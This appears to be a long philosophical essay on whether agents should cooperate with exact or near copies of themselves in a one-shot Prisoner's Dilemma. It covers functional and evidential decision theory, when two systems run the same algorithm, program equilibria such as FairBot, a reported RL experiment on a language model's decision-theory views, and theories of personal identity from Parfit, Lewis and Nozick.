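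In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, and Soares and Fallenstein show how this can lead to a bad decision. They describe a version of updateless decision theory that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for an act and a proof that if the algorithm outputs that act, the outcome will follow. It recommends the first act for which it finds a proof. Suppose it evaluates the options of a trivial program that always outputs "Low", where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Because one can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", one can also prove that "if the program outputs Medium, the outcome is 3", so the search may recommend Medium as the best act.

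The method works better when an agent uses it to evaluate its own options. Suppose both copies choose by this search, going through the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in order. If a player found a proof that defecting yields 5, it would defect. Its copy would defect too, and the payoff would be 1, which contradicts the proof. No such proof can exist, then, as long as the axioms prove only truths. The same reasoning rules out a proof that cooperating yields 5 or that defecting yields 3. A proof that cooperating yields 3 is easy to find, because both players run the same search and so make the same choice. Both therefore cooperate.

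This method gives a precise argument for cooperation between deterministic copies, but only for an idealised machine that can always tell whether a proof exists. It also fails when chance affects the outcome, because there may then be no proof that an act leads to any particular payoff.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that an agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. Her copy runs the function she actually uses, so if she imagines replacing only her own, she loses the link between their choices. To keep the link, she has to imagine that the copy's function behaves like the new one, which is again impossible.

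Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem in their formula by assuming that the agent already has the right graph. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory method for constructing such graphs, but regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People can also think about what others would have predicted about them if they had been going to choose differently.

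The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true. An agent who has worked out that her function gives "cooperate" is more like someone asking what would follow if 7 were even. Before she has worked it out, she can treat both outputs as possible, but then she could use conditional probabilities and follow the evidential version instead.

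MacDermott and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how an agent could learn what FDT requires her to know. A follower of EDT can record what similar agents do and what they get, and a follower of CDT can assign acts at random and see what happens. But nobody can run an experiment in which every instance of a program gives a different output from the one it actually gives. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

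For exact copies, there is little doubt about which graph a follower of FDT should draw, since the two outputs must change together. The right graph is less clear when the other player runs a similar but not identical algorithm. Levinstein and Soares think a change in the follower's output should still carry over to a decent approximation of her, but they acknowledge that no full theory of similarity between algorithms exists.

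## When two agents run the same algorithm

On the algorithmic view, two players are one agent if they run the same algorithm, so there has to be a fact about which algorithm each of them runs. FDT has a similar requirement, because its followers have to distinguish outputs that depend on their own decision function from outputs that merely happen to match that function's.

### Functions, algorithms, programs and runs

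People use the word "algorithm" loosely for several different things. Take the task of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

- A *function* pairs each input with an output, such as 3 with 6 and 100 with 5,050.
- An *algorithm* is a method for getting from the input to the output. One method adds the numbers one at a time. Another multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result.
- A *program* is a text that spells out an algorithm in a particular language.
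- A *run* is a physical event in which a machine carries out a program on a particular input.

The two methods of adding always give the same answer, so they compute the same function, but they are different algorithms. When *n* is 100, the slow method takes 99 additions and the quick one takes three operations.

Exact copies of a program differ only in their runs. Someone who thinks she is an algorithm can therefore play against an exact copy without specifying whether she means the function, the method or the text, but she has to specify once the other player is slightly different. Suppose a programmer rewrites the copy's code so that it reaches all the same moves by a quicker method. The rewritten copy is still the same agent if an agent is a function, but a different one if an agent is a method. Functional decision theory (FDT) identifies the agent by the function, so it recommends cooperating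 with the rewritten copy too.

Two agents can give the same output on a single input without running the same algorithm. A program that always outputs "cooperate" will match an agent who has worked out that she should cooperate, but it would have cooperated whatever she had worked out, so she would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

### Whether a rock could run the same algorithm

It is harder to say when a physical system carries out a given algorithm. Philosophers call this the problem of *implementation*. The voltages in a machine aren't inherently numbers or moves, so someone has to match physical states with steps of the computation. If any matching is allowed, almost every physical system counts as carrying out almost any algorithm.

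Hilary Putnam argued for roughly this conclusion in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose an algorithm goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second. If we call its states in seconds one and three "A" and its states in seconds two and four "B", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle claimed in 1990 that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him matched the structure of the word processor WordStar. He concluded that a physical system computes something only relative to an observer who interprets it.

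David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the labels must also fit what would have happened from other states and with other inputs, because an algorithm specifies that too. Putnam's labels fit the rock's history, but they don't determine what the rock would have done if it had started in B. Chalmers noticed that a rock with a reliable clock and a dial inside it could still pass a simple version of this test. He therefore also required that when an algorithm's state has several parts, each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

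A decision algorithm takes payoffs as input and outputs a move. To run it, a machine must also output the right move when the payoffs change or the other player is a stranger, which a rock does not do. But Chalmers's test still allows one machine to run many algorithms at once. For example, a laptop running a chess program also runs every subroutine in it.

Exact copies cause little trouble even without an agreed test for whether two agents run the same algorithm. Any labelling on which the agent's machine runs a certain algorithm also fits the copy's machine, because the two machines are identical. Someone could deny that they run the same algorithm only by interpreting identical machines differently.

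### Two calculators

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it is a serious problem for FDT that people can interpret the same machine differently. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land. The foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, so for 2 + 3 it displays −5 instead of 5.

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but displays every answer with the opposite sign. If the minus sign means the same in both places, the foreign calculator computes a different function, because it works out the sum and then reverses the sign. But if people there put a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, it computes the same function and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that there is no deeper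 fact about whether they run the same algorithm. He says the same of an agent and a predictor who simulates her. Whether functional decision theory recommends taking one of Newcomb's boxes or both would then depend on an arbitrary choice of notation.

One reader answered that the notation doesn't matter. If a simulation prints its answers in French, the agent can still translate them and see which outcomes correspond. Likewise, anyone who knows what one of the two calculators displays can work out what the other displays, and if the sum had been different, both displays would have been different. FDT needs only this link, whether or not we call the two functions the same. In the copy case, the payoffs also determine which translation to use, since the button that sends the other player a million dollars counts as cooperating, whatever its label.

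MacAskill expects his objection to apply to links between different algorithms too. With enough freedom in translating, even Putnam's rock can be read as a notation for anything. But the foreign calculator's translation rule, "reverse the sign", works for sums that nobody has done yet, so a traveller could use the calculator to learn what 6288 + 1048 is. She could only draw up a table for translating the rock's states after working out the answers herself. It seems reasonable to count only translations that can give us answers we don't already have, although this is not yet a precise rule.

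MacAskill also worries about too many matches. If physical processes run many algorithms at once, some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's decision algorithm. Under FDT, she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice of box. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, agrees that a successful account must avoid this result and sees it as one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks we need facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. He also points out that Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are partly subjective, though he admits that less indeterminacy is better.

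### How much detail to include

Suppose one copy sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. If the colour of the walls counts as part of the input, the copies have different inputs, and imagining a different output for the red room implies nothing about the output for the blue room. So an agent who describes her situation in too much detail can't infer what her copy would do by imagining a different choice of her own.

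If an agent describes her algorithm in too little detail, she will infer links to other players that don't exist. "Something that reads four payoffs and picks a move" fits everyone who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, including people who are certain to defect. If she treated all of them as herself, she would cooperate even with the defectors and get nothing from those games.

The natural solution is to include only what affects the choice. If the program never uses the colour of the walls, it provably gives the same output in both rooms. Soares takes this idea further by distinguishing a person from the part of her that makes a particular decision. Two people playing a simple game may do the same short calculation and make the same move, but if each were asked for a drawing that would make a child laugh, they would draw different things, because a drawing depends on much more of the person.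 Soares thinks rational cooperation requires two people to share only the part that makes the decision. He would say that the calculation they share controls them both, not that either person controls the other.

On this account, how much detail to include depends on the problem and on how people decide. The same two people share an algorithm when they play the game but not when they draw. Someone still torn between theories of choice brings more of her own character and history to the decision than someone who has settled on one.

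That works for FDT, which needs only a function for the problem at hand. But it is awkward for someone who wants to say that she *is* an algorithm, because she seems to have a different one for each kind of decision. The fragment she shares with a stranger in a simple game also leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes her from him.

### When the copy is slightly different

Small differences between the players' algorithms can make FDT recommend defecting. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin imagines two players who both try to follow FDT but can only approximate it. For instance, one might estimate the expected payoffs from random samples while the other uses rules of thumb. In a graph of this situation, the output of the ideal theory influences each approximation's output separately, so if a player intervenes on her own output, the other player's stays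 the same. She therefore gains 1 + *p* by defecting, just as under CDT.

Kollin prefers the evidential version of the theory, which uses conditional probabilities instead of interventions. To see how it helps, suppose that each player makes the ideally recommended move 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Neither knows what the ideal recommendation is, and both start out thinking that either move is equally likely. If one player finds herself cooperating, she should be 90% confident that the ideal theory recommends it. The probability that the other player cooperates is then:

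0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This is above the threshold of 5/7. With the payoffs used so far, her expected payoff is 2.46 if she cooperates and 1.72 if she defects, so she should cooperate. If she already knew what the ideal theory recommended, she would learn nothing more about the other player's move from her own, and she should defect.

Ordinary EDT gives the same answers, and its followers need only *q*, the probability of a match, without having to decide whether the two algorithms are the same. Cooperating is worth 7*q* − 5 more than defecting, so its advantage shrinks gradually as the players become less alike, from 2 for an exact copy to 0 when *q* is 5/7. But cooperation isn't guaranteed, because, as Kollin notes, the link between two systems' choices could become quite weak if their developers start them from slightly different principles and let them evolve.

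A defender of FDT could point out that the other player *might* be using exactly the same approximation. Let *s* be the probability of this, and let *p* now be the probability that a player with a different approximation cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*s* + 3*p*(1 − *s*), and defecting is worth *s* + (1 + 4*p*)(1 − *s*). Cooperating is better when:

2*s* > (1 − *s*)(1 + *p*)

So *s* must be above one third if players with different approximations always defect, and above one half if they always cooperate. Kollin thinks *s* would be too small in reality, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory.

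Each player could instead intervene on the output of the *ideal* theory, since this would change both approximations. Kollin finds the idea plausible at first sight but isn't sure that it is legitimate. A player actually determines the output of her own approximation. If that output has no effect on the other player, she is only pretending that it does by intervening on the ideal theory.

The players might also follow the theory perfectly in a problem as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they only approximate it elsewhere. Kollin replies that they would have to separate the easy problems from the hard ones in exactly the same way. He treats an algorithm as a complete table that pairs each situation with an act, so a single different entry makes a different algorithm. This seems too strict, because FDT's formula uses the function's output for the information the agent actually has.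 It shouldn't matter here that the two players would fill in their tax returns differently. Kollin's argument is stronger for messy decisions where neither player can work out the ideal answer.

MacAskill raises a related problem about sudden changes. In a series of Newcomb problems where the process that fills the opaque box gradually becomes more like a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point make FDT switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one. One reader replied that such switches happen all the time, as when a traveller choosing between two hotels switches because a small price change makes the other one cheaper.

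But when the traveller switches, the hotels are almost equally good, so her choice hardly matters. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the advantage of taking one box could jump from minus $1,000 to nearly $999,000. The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees, and measuring those degrees would require the theory of algorithmic similarity that Levinstein and Soares admit is missing.

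### Cooperation between different programs

Players who can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even if they aren't alike. Game theorists study a version in which two people each submit a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither person could do better by submitting a different one.

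In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and Howard each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other's program defects. Both submitting it is therefore an equilibrium, but a brittle one, because the programs would defect if their code differed by a single space. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and look for something more flexible.

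If two programs instead try to predict each other's moves by simulating each other, neither will ever finish. Barasz and colleagues therefore study FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects.

It might seem that two FairBots could just as well end up defecting, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. *Löb's theorem* shows that they cooperate. According to this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

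1. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate.
2. Then there is a proof for each FairBot that the other cooperates.
3. Each FairBot finds its proof, so both cooperate.

The formal system can prove that step 3 follows from step 1, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, without assuming anything. Both programs find the proof if they can search for long enough. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems.

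As long as its formal system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the program that always cooperates, but cooperates with itself. It and FairBot also cooperate with each other, even though they compute different functions.

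The situation of these programs differs from the copy case because each one's move depends on what it reads in the other's code. If a person submits a program that always defects, she causes her opponent's FairBot to defect. Even a follower of CDT would therefore have reason to submit FairBot against another FairBot.

### Cooperation based on similarity

Players often can't read each other's code in full. Oesterheld and colleagues show in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) that seeing a single number that measures how different they are can be enough for players to cooperate. In their main example, each person submits a threshold, and her program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If the thresholds are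 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the program with the lower threshold cooperates with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 1/2.

The payoffs are 3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. If both people choose a threshold of 1, their programs always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers slightly, to 1 − *d*. Her program now defects with probability 2*d*, which raises her average payoff by 2*d*. But the gap between the thresholds also makes the other program defect with probability *d*, which lowers her average payoff by 3*d*. She loses *d* overall, so she has no reason to lower her threshold.

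The two people could also get stuck in an equilibrium where both choose a threshold of 0 or less and their programs always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what she could get if the other tried to minimize her payoff. A single number therefore allows the same cooperative outcomes as the full code.

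They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Networks that started with random policies and took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random policies, the networks reached partly cooperative equilibria.

Training can also make a language model less willing to cooperate with its own copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts describing games against another instance of the model. Each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 2 and the cooperator scored −1. At each of 70 steps, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced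 those that beat the group's average. If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores about −0.07 and a defecting one about 1.07, so the training favours defecting. In 1,000 samples, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory after training as before. It called cooperating with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 answers, up from none. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. These results don't show that CDT is right about copies, because the scoring holds the other 15 answers fixed, much as CDT holds the copy's move fixed.

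## Whether an exact copy is the same person

People sometimes say they would cooperate with an exact copy because "that's me in there". If they are right, the game isn't between two people. Philosophers have long argued about what makes someone the same person, often by imagining copies, so their theories are a natural place to look for support for this claim.

Suppose a machine scans a woman called Ruth on Monday without harming her and builds an exact duplicate of her out of new matter. On Tuesday the two women play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms. East, the woman in the east room, has Ruth's original body, and West, the woman in the west room, has the new one. The rooms look alike and both women remember walking into the machine, so neither can tell which of the two she is.

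### Exactly alike but two

"The same" can mean two things. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) illustrates them with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, or *qualitatively identical*, but they are still two balls. If Parfit paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball, or *numerically identical* with the ball it was before. East and West are qualitatively identical. To say that West *is* East is to say that they are also numerically identical.

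There is a simple argument that they are not:

1. If East and West are one and the same thing, whatever is true of East is true of West.
2. East is in the east room, and West is not.
3. So East and West are two things.

The payoffs also imply that the copies are two people. Each woman gets her own payoff, and the rules allow one to get 5 while the other gets nothing. If the two are deterministic, they will win equal amounts, but a thief could still rob West and leave East's winnings alone. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a machine on Earth scans him and builds a replica on Mars. He can talk to the replica over a video link, but when he pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. He concludes that they are two people.

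East is a whole player, who can think, choose and win money on her own. Someone might answer that one person is in both rooms, just as a bather can have one foot in hot water and the other in cold, but the comparison fails because each foot is only part of the bather.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes the *population question*, which is how many people there are at one time, from the *persistence question*, which is what it takes for a person to exist from one time to another. Whether West is East is a population question. Most theories of personal identity are about persistence, so they are better suited to determining which of Tuesday's women, if either, is Monday's Ruth.

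### Two tokens of one type

Someone who thinks her copy is herself can reply that East and West are two tokens of one type, like two printed copies of the same word. If the person is the type rather than a token, there is only one person in the game.

This avoids the contradiction, because the two locations belong to the tokens and not to the type. But most philosophers think that types are abstract, with no location and no power to cause anything. As Liebesman explains in *Types and Tokens*, C. S. Peirce, who introduced the distinction in 1906, held that the word type "the" can't lie visibly on a page, since only its tokens can. If Ruth is an abstract type, she has never been in a room, and she can't press a button or spend her winnings. Some philosophers also think that types are eternal and unchanging, in which case she existed before her birth and has never learned anything.

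Some philosophers don't accept this view of types. Liebesman and Magidor argue that a song or a novel can share many properties with its performances or copies, including some locations. Caplan and Matheson think a musical work is a material object made up of all its performances, although they conclude that it is therefore not a type.

Perhaps a person is the sum of all her copies. She would then have one part in each room and could press both buttons. But she would also collect both payoffs, so she would not be either of the two selfish players in the dilemma.

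### Bodies and organisms

On the *bodily view*, you are whoever has your body. *Animalism* is the view that you are a biological organism. Most animalists, including Eric Olson, think that an organism persists through physical continuity, whatever happens to its mind. Other philosophers require only that enough of the brain continues to exist. On all of these views, East is Ruth and West is someone else, whose body is one day old.

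Bernard Williams supported the bodily view with an argument about copies, which philosophers call the *reduplication argument*. He imagined a man called Charlie who loses his memories and acquires those of Guy Fawkes. If this made Charlie Fawkes, then the same change in his brother on the same day would make the brother Fawkes too, and they can't both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that having someone's memories is not enough to make you that person.

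Campbell objects in *Self* that it seems just as possible to "print off" several bodies as several minds. But West is still not the same person as Ruth on the bodily view, which requires Ruth's body to have continued to exist from Monday to Tuesday. Only East's body did that, and West's just resembles it.

In a harder case, a brain divides and each half goes into a different body. According to *Reading Williams* (1999), a set of Pomona College course notes, Williams denied that this would reduplicate the person either.

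The most common objection to animalism concerns brain transplants. If surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another head, most people think she would go with it, but most animalists say she would stay behind with an empty skull. The objection doesn't support West's claim to be Ruth, because her brain is still in East's head.

Animalism also doesn't cover many copy cases. It is the view that *we* are organisms, but it allows that there could be people who aren't, such as intelligent robots. Determining whether two running programs are one agent therefore requires a different theory.

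### Psychological continuity and branching

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century think that the continuity of a person's mind makes her the same person over time. The simplest version of this view uses memory as the test. But suppose that a student pays a library fine. As a lawyer in middle age, she remembers paying it. As an old woman, she remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. That is impossible, because identity is *transitive*: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

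Parfit therefore uses *psychological continuity*, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. Two people at different times are psychologically *connected* if, for example, one remembers what the other experienced, carries out an intention the other formed or still holds a belief the other held. The connection is strong if, over each day, there are at least half as many of these links as in the lives of nearly all actual people. The old woman is strongly connected to the woman she was yesterday, who was strongly connected to the woman she was the day before, and so on back to the student.

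West seems to remember Ruth's life and intends to do what Ruth planned. Whether this counts as continuity depends on how she came by these states. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the theory:

- **Narrow:** the continuity must have its normal cause, which includes the survival of the same brain.
- **Wide:** any reliable cause will do.
- **Widest:** any cause at all will do.

East is continuous with Ruth on all three versions. West is continuous with her on the widest version and, if the machine is reliable, on the wide one too. Parfit thinks the choice between these versions is not very important. He compares West's position to that of a blind person whose artificial eyes give her accurate visual experiences. Even if we refuse to call this "seeing", it is just as good.

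If both women are continuous with Ruth, and continuity is enough for identity, then East is Ruth and West is Ruth. East and West would then be the same person, but the simple argument showed that they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this *branching problem* with a surgical example. A person can survive with only half a brain, so if surgeons put each half of your brain into a different empty head, both of the resulting people would be continuous with you.

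The usual solution is to add that a later person is you only if nobody else is also continuous with you at that time. Then neither East nor West is Ruth, and she ceased to exist on Monday although the machine didn't hurt her. This is hard to believe, because she would have survived if the machine had broken down before it finished West.

Robert Nozick's *closest continuer theory* (*Philosophical Explanations*, 1981) gives a more plausible answer. On this theory, a later person is you if her characteristics grew out of yours and nobody else continues you as closely or more closely. Nozick's example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove abroad. If a few members kept meeting in Istanbul and the rest were dead, the Istanbul group would be the Circle. But if a larger group had also kept meeting in America, that group might be the Circle instead.

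Under the closest-continuer theory, East is Ruth because she continues Ruth in both body and mind. If the scan had destroyed Ruth's old body, West would have been Ruth. One drawback is that West's identity depends on what happened to a different body in another room. The theory also implies that neither is Ruth if the two are equally close. But under this theory, East and West are never the same person.

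### Two people all along

Another possibility is that two people had walked into the machine, so nobody died on Monday. Lewis first put forward this view in 1976 and defends it in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983). He thinks a person is made up of brief *stages*, somewhat as a train is made up of cars. Lewis holds that stages belong to one person exactly when they are psychologically continuous, as Ted Sider explains in *All the World's a Stage*.

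One series of stages runs through the scan to East, and another runs through it to West. The two people shared every stage until the scan, like two roads that run together before they fork. If so, "Ruth" was a name for two people who had always been in the same place and thought the same thoughts. On Tuesday these two people are in different rooms.

Many philosophers doubt that people have stages. Lewis argues that a stage could appear out of thin air and vanish a moment later, and that another could then appear in the same place. A whole world of such stages could match ours in every local quality and causal connection. He thinks our world has no further features that could distinguish it from that one, so ours must be a world of stages too. An opponent will say that our world does have a further feature, because it also contains people who are wholly present at every moment of their lives.

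Because the two people share Monday's stages, they also share Monday's thoughts. Suppose Ruth learns before the scan that one of the two women will die soon after it. Lewis says that neither person can then want *herself* to survive, because they share a single thought, which can't be about one of them rather than the other. They can want at least one of them to survive, or want both to.

Parfit objected that a person who dies soon after the copying doesn't get the survival she wanted just because somebody else lives on. Lewis replies that she probably wanted at least one of them to survive, and she gets that. He illustrates this desire with a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. The insurer records your mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a new body if you die. Someone who would be fairly content with this insurance mainly wants at least one of her future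 selves to live.

On Lewis's view, the players' selfishness can begin only after the copying. When Ruth hopes on Monday to win money, she hopes for it on behalf of both future players. By Tuesday, East and West have separate hopes that are exactly alike, but each hopes to win money for herself.

### Whether identity matters

Parfit thinks that philosophers have given too much importance to personal identity. As a *reductionist*, he believes that a person's existence consists only in a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events. He compares people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule covers this situation, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even if we know everything that happened.

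He supports this view by imagining a series of operations, in each of which surgeons replace slightly more of his cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at 30. At the start of the series he clearly survives, and at the end the surgeons have destroyed him and built a copy of her. If there were always an answer to whether the patient was still him, then at some point in the series a few cells would make the difference between his life and his death, and nobody could ever discover where that point was. He finds it easier to believe that the middle cases have no answer.

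If the scan had destroyed Ruth's old body, Parfit would say that "West is Ruth" and "West is someone exactly like Ruth" are two descriptions of the same outcome. But he doesn't say this about East and West. Their lives overlap, so it makes a real difference which of them is about to be in pain.

Parfit's main claim is that identity is not what matters in survival. Branching cases help show why. Most people facing the division of their brain would want both halves to survive rather than just one. If branching ends a person's life, these people prefer death to survival, yet their preference seems reasonable. So they have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with them, whether or not that person is them.

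In Parfit's (1987) version of the copying story, the scanner damages his heart, and his healthy replica on Mars promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit says his prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival". Many people would find the replica's promises less consoling. But if Parfit is right, East could face death on Wednesday fairly calmly, knowing West would live on. It doesn't follow that West is East, or that West's winnings on Tuesday are as good for East as her own.

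Some animalists also separate identity from what matters. In *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Gurba (2023) describes Olson and David Shoemaker as holding that our identity over time has no bearing on practical matters such as self-concern. Gurba disagrees and thinks any account of identity has ethical implications.

### Patterns and a single subject

Only two kinds of theory count West as the same person as East. In one, a person is a pattern or type, which is close to the algorithmic view of the agent. Walker defends a more moderate version in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. If you moved your mind to a computer, he argues, you would lose your identity as a token but keep your identity as a type. He thinks both matter, but that saving the type may be worth losing the token. On this account, West is the same type as East but a different token.

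Deciding how much detail the type should include is as hard for persons as it is for algorithms. If it includes every memory, Ruth became a different person each time she formed a new one, but if it includes only her general character and habits, it might also fit a stranger who is very like her.

On the other theory, all experience belongs to a single subject. Arnold Zuboff defended it in *One self* (1990), and Daniel Kolak defended a similar view in *I Am You* (2004). Zuboff thinks you would still have existed if a different body had been born in place of yours, or if your genes and memories had been different. On his view, neither a particular token nor a detailed type makes you who you are, so every conscious being could be you.

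Zuboff's argument about types is statistical. If you could have existed only with one particular pattern of genes or memories, it would be an enormous coincidence that this pattern occurred, because only a tiny proportion of the patterns that might have defined someone's identity ever occur in nature. There is no coincidence if you are the subject of all experience, because you would have existed whichever patterns occurred.

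Zuboff's argument is like a lottery winner concluding that every ticket must have won. Somebody's pattern was going to occur, and whoever had it could have reasoned the same way. Zuboff's supporters can reply that you have to explain why *you* exist, not just why somebody does. But they are then assuming that there was already a fact about which patterns would be you, and someone who thinks you are simply Ruth's organism will not accept that.

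Even if Zuboff is right, his view does little to explain why people would cooperate with a copy in particular. On his view, East would be the same person as her opponent even if the opponent were a stranger and there had been no scan on Monday.

The verdicts on Tuesday's game are as follows:

| View | Which woman is Monday's Ruth? | Is West the same person as East? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily view and animalism | East | No |
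| Psychological continuity, normal cause only | East | No |
| Psychological continuity, any cause, no branching | Neither | No |
| Closest continuer | East | No |
| Shared stages | "Ruth" named two people, who are now East and West | No |
| Identity is not what matters | Not an important question | No |
| Person as a type | Both are tokens of her type | Yes as a type, no as a token |
| One subject of all experience | Both, and so is everyone else | Yes |

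### A duplicate with no shared past

Now suppose that West formed by chance instead of coming from a machine. If the universe is infinite, atoms somewhere may have fallen into exactly the arrangement of Ruth's body, memories included. West seems to remember the breakfast Ruth had on Monday, but that breakfast played no part in causing the memory.

Parfit shows why the cause of a memory matters with the example of a climber who falls and is unconscious for a while. A friend later tells the climber what the friend had shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but he isn't remembering it, because his apparent memory comes from the friend's story. Similarly, the duplicate's mind matches Ruth's but doesn't derive from it. So she isn't psychologically continuous with Ruth, even on the widest version of psychological continuity,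 which accepts any cause but still requires one. She also isn't a continuer of Ruth in Nozick's sense, and she shares no stages with her.

The chance duplicate is exactly like Ruth, but whether a type view counts it as Ruth depends on what kind of type a person is. Liebesman discusses the written word "car", which means a vehicle in English and "because" in French. The English and French inscriptions can look exactly the same, but they are tokens of different words. "Tire" and "tyre" look different but are tokens of the same word. If persons are types in the way that words are, a shared history may matter more than an exact match.

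EDT and FDT also recommend cooperating with the chance duplicate if she is deterministic and has the same information as Ruth, because their moves are then certain to match. The link between the players' choices therefore doesn't depend on the shared past that most theories of personal identity require.

Being the same person doesn't guarantee that choices will match, either. Ruth at fifty is the same person as Ruth at twenty, but she might defect where her younger self would have cooperated. It also doesn't mean that one choice settles another. Ruth is the same person as the girl in her old class photograph, but nothing she decides now settles what that girl did at school.

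A theory of personal identity can help Ruth decide on Monday whether to fear the machine, and help a court decide which woman owns her house on Tuesday. Even if the theory implied that West and East were the same person, East would still need a reason to think that her decision settled what happened in the other room. Some philosophers build in such a reason by defining a person as whatever decides and acts from a single point of view. They must then work out how much a single decision settles before they can say whether East and West are the same person.

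## Choosing for the copy and caring about the copy

When East says that the woman in the west room is her, she could mean that her decision settles what West does, so when she presses "cooperate", she presses it in both rooms. Or she could mean that West's winnings count as her own. The first claim is about the *unit of choice*, which is whatever a decision settles, either one body's act or the acts of all the copies. The second is about the *unit of concern*, which is everyone whose payoffs the agent counts as her own.

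Choosing for the copy and caring about the copy don't imply each other. A woman whose thermostat heats both her own flat and her neighbour's decides how warm the neighbour will be, but she can set it purely for her own comfort. A father may care about his daughter's exam as much as if it were his own, but he can't sit it for her.

In the copy case, either claim is enough to make East cooperate. Where her decision settles only her own move, the first figure in each cell below is for when West cooperates and the second for when she defects:

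| What East's decision settles | Whose payoffs she counts | Cooperating | Defecting | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own move | Her own | 3 or 0 | 5 or 1 | Defect |
| Her own move | Both equally | 6 or 5 | 5 or 2 | Cooperate |
| Both moves | Her own | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Both moves | Both equally | 6 | 2 | Cooperate |

The third row depends on exact copies having to make the same move. If East could choose a separate move for each room and cared only about herself, she would defect, have West cooperate, and collect 5.

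### How much concern is enough

Suppose that East counts each unit West gets as worth *w* units of her own. If *w* is 0 she is selfish, and if *w* is 1 she cares about West as much as about herself. Her payoffs are then:

| | West cooperates | West defects |
|---|---|---|
| **East cooperates** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **East defects** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If West cooperates, East does better by cooperating when 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, that is, when *w* is above 2/3. If West defects, East does better by cooperating when 5*w* is more than 1 + *w*, that is, when *w* is above 1/4. So when *w* is above 2/3, cooperating dominates, and CDT recommends it even if East doesn't know that West is like her.

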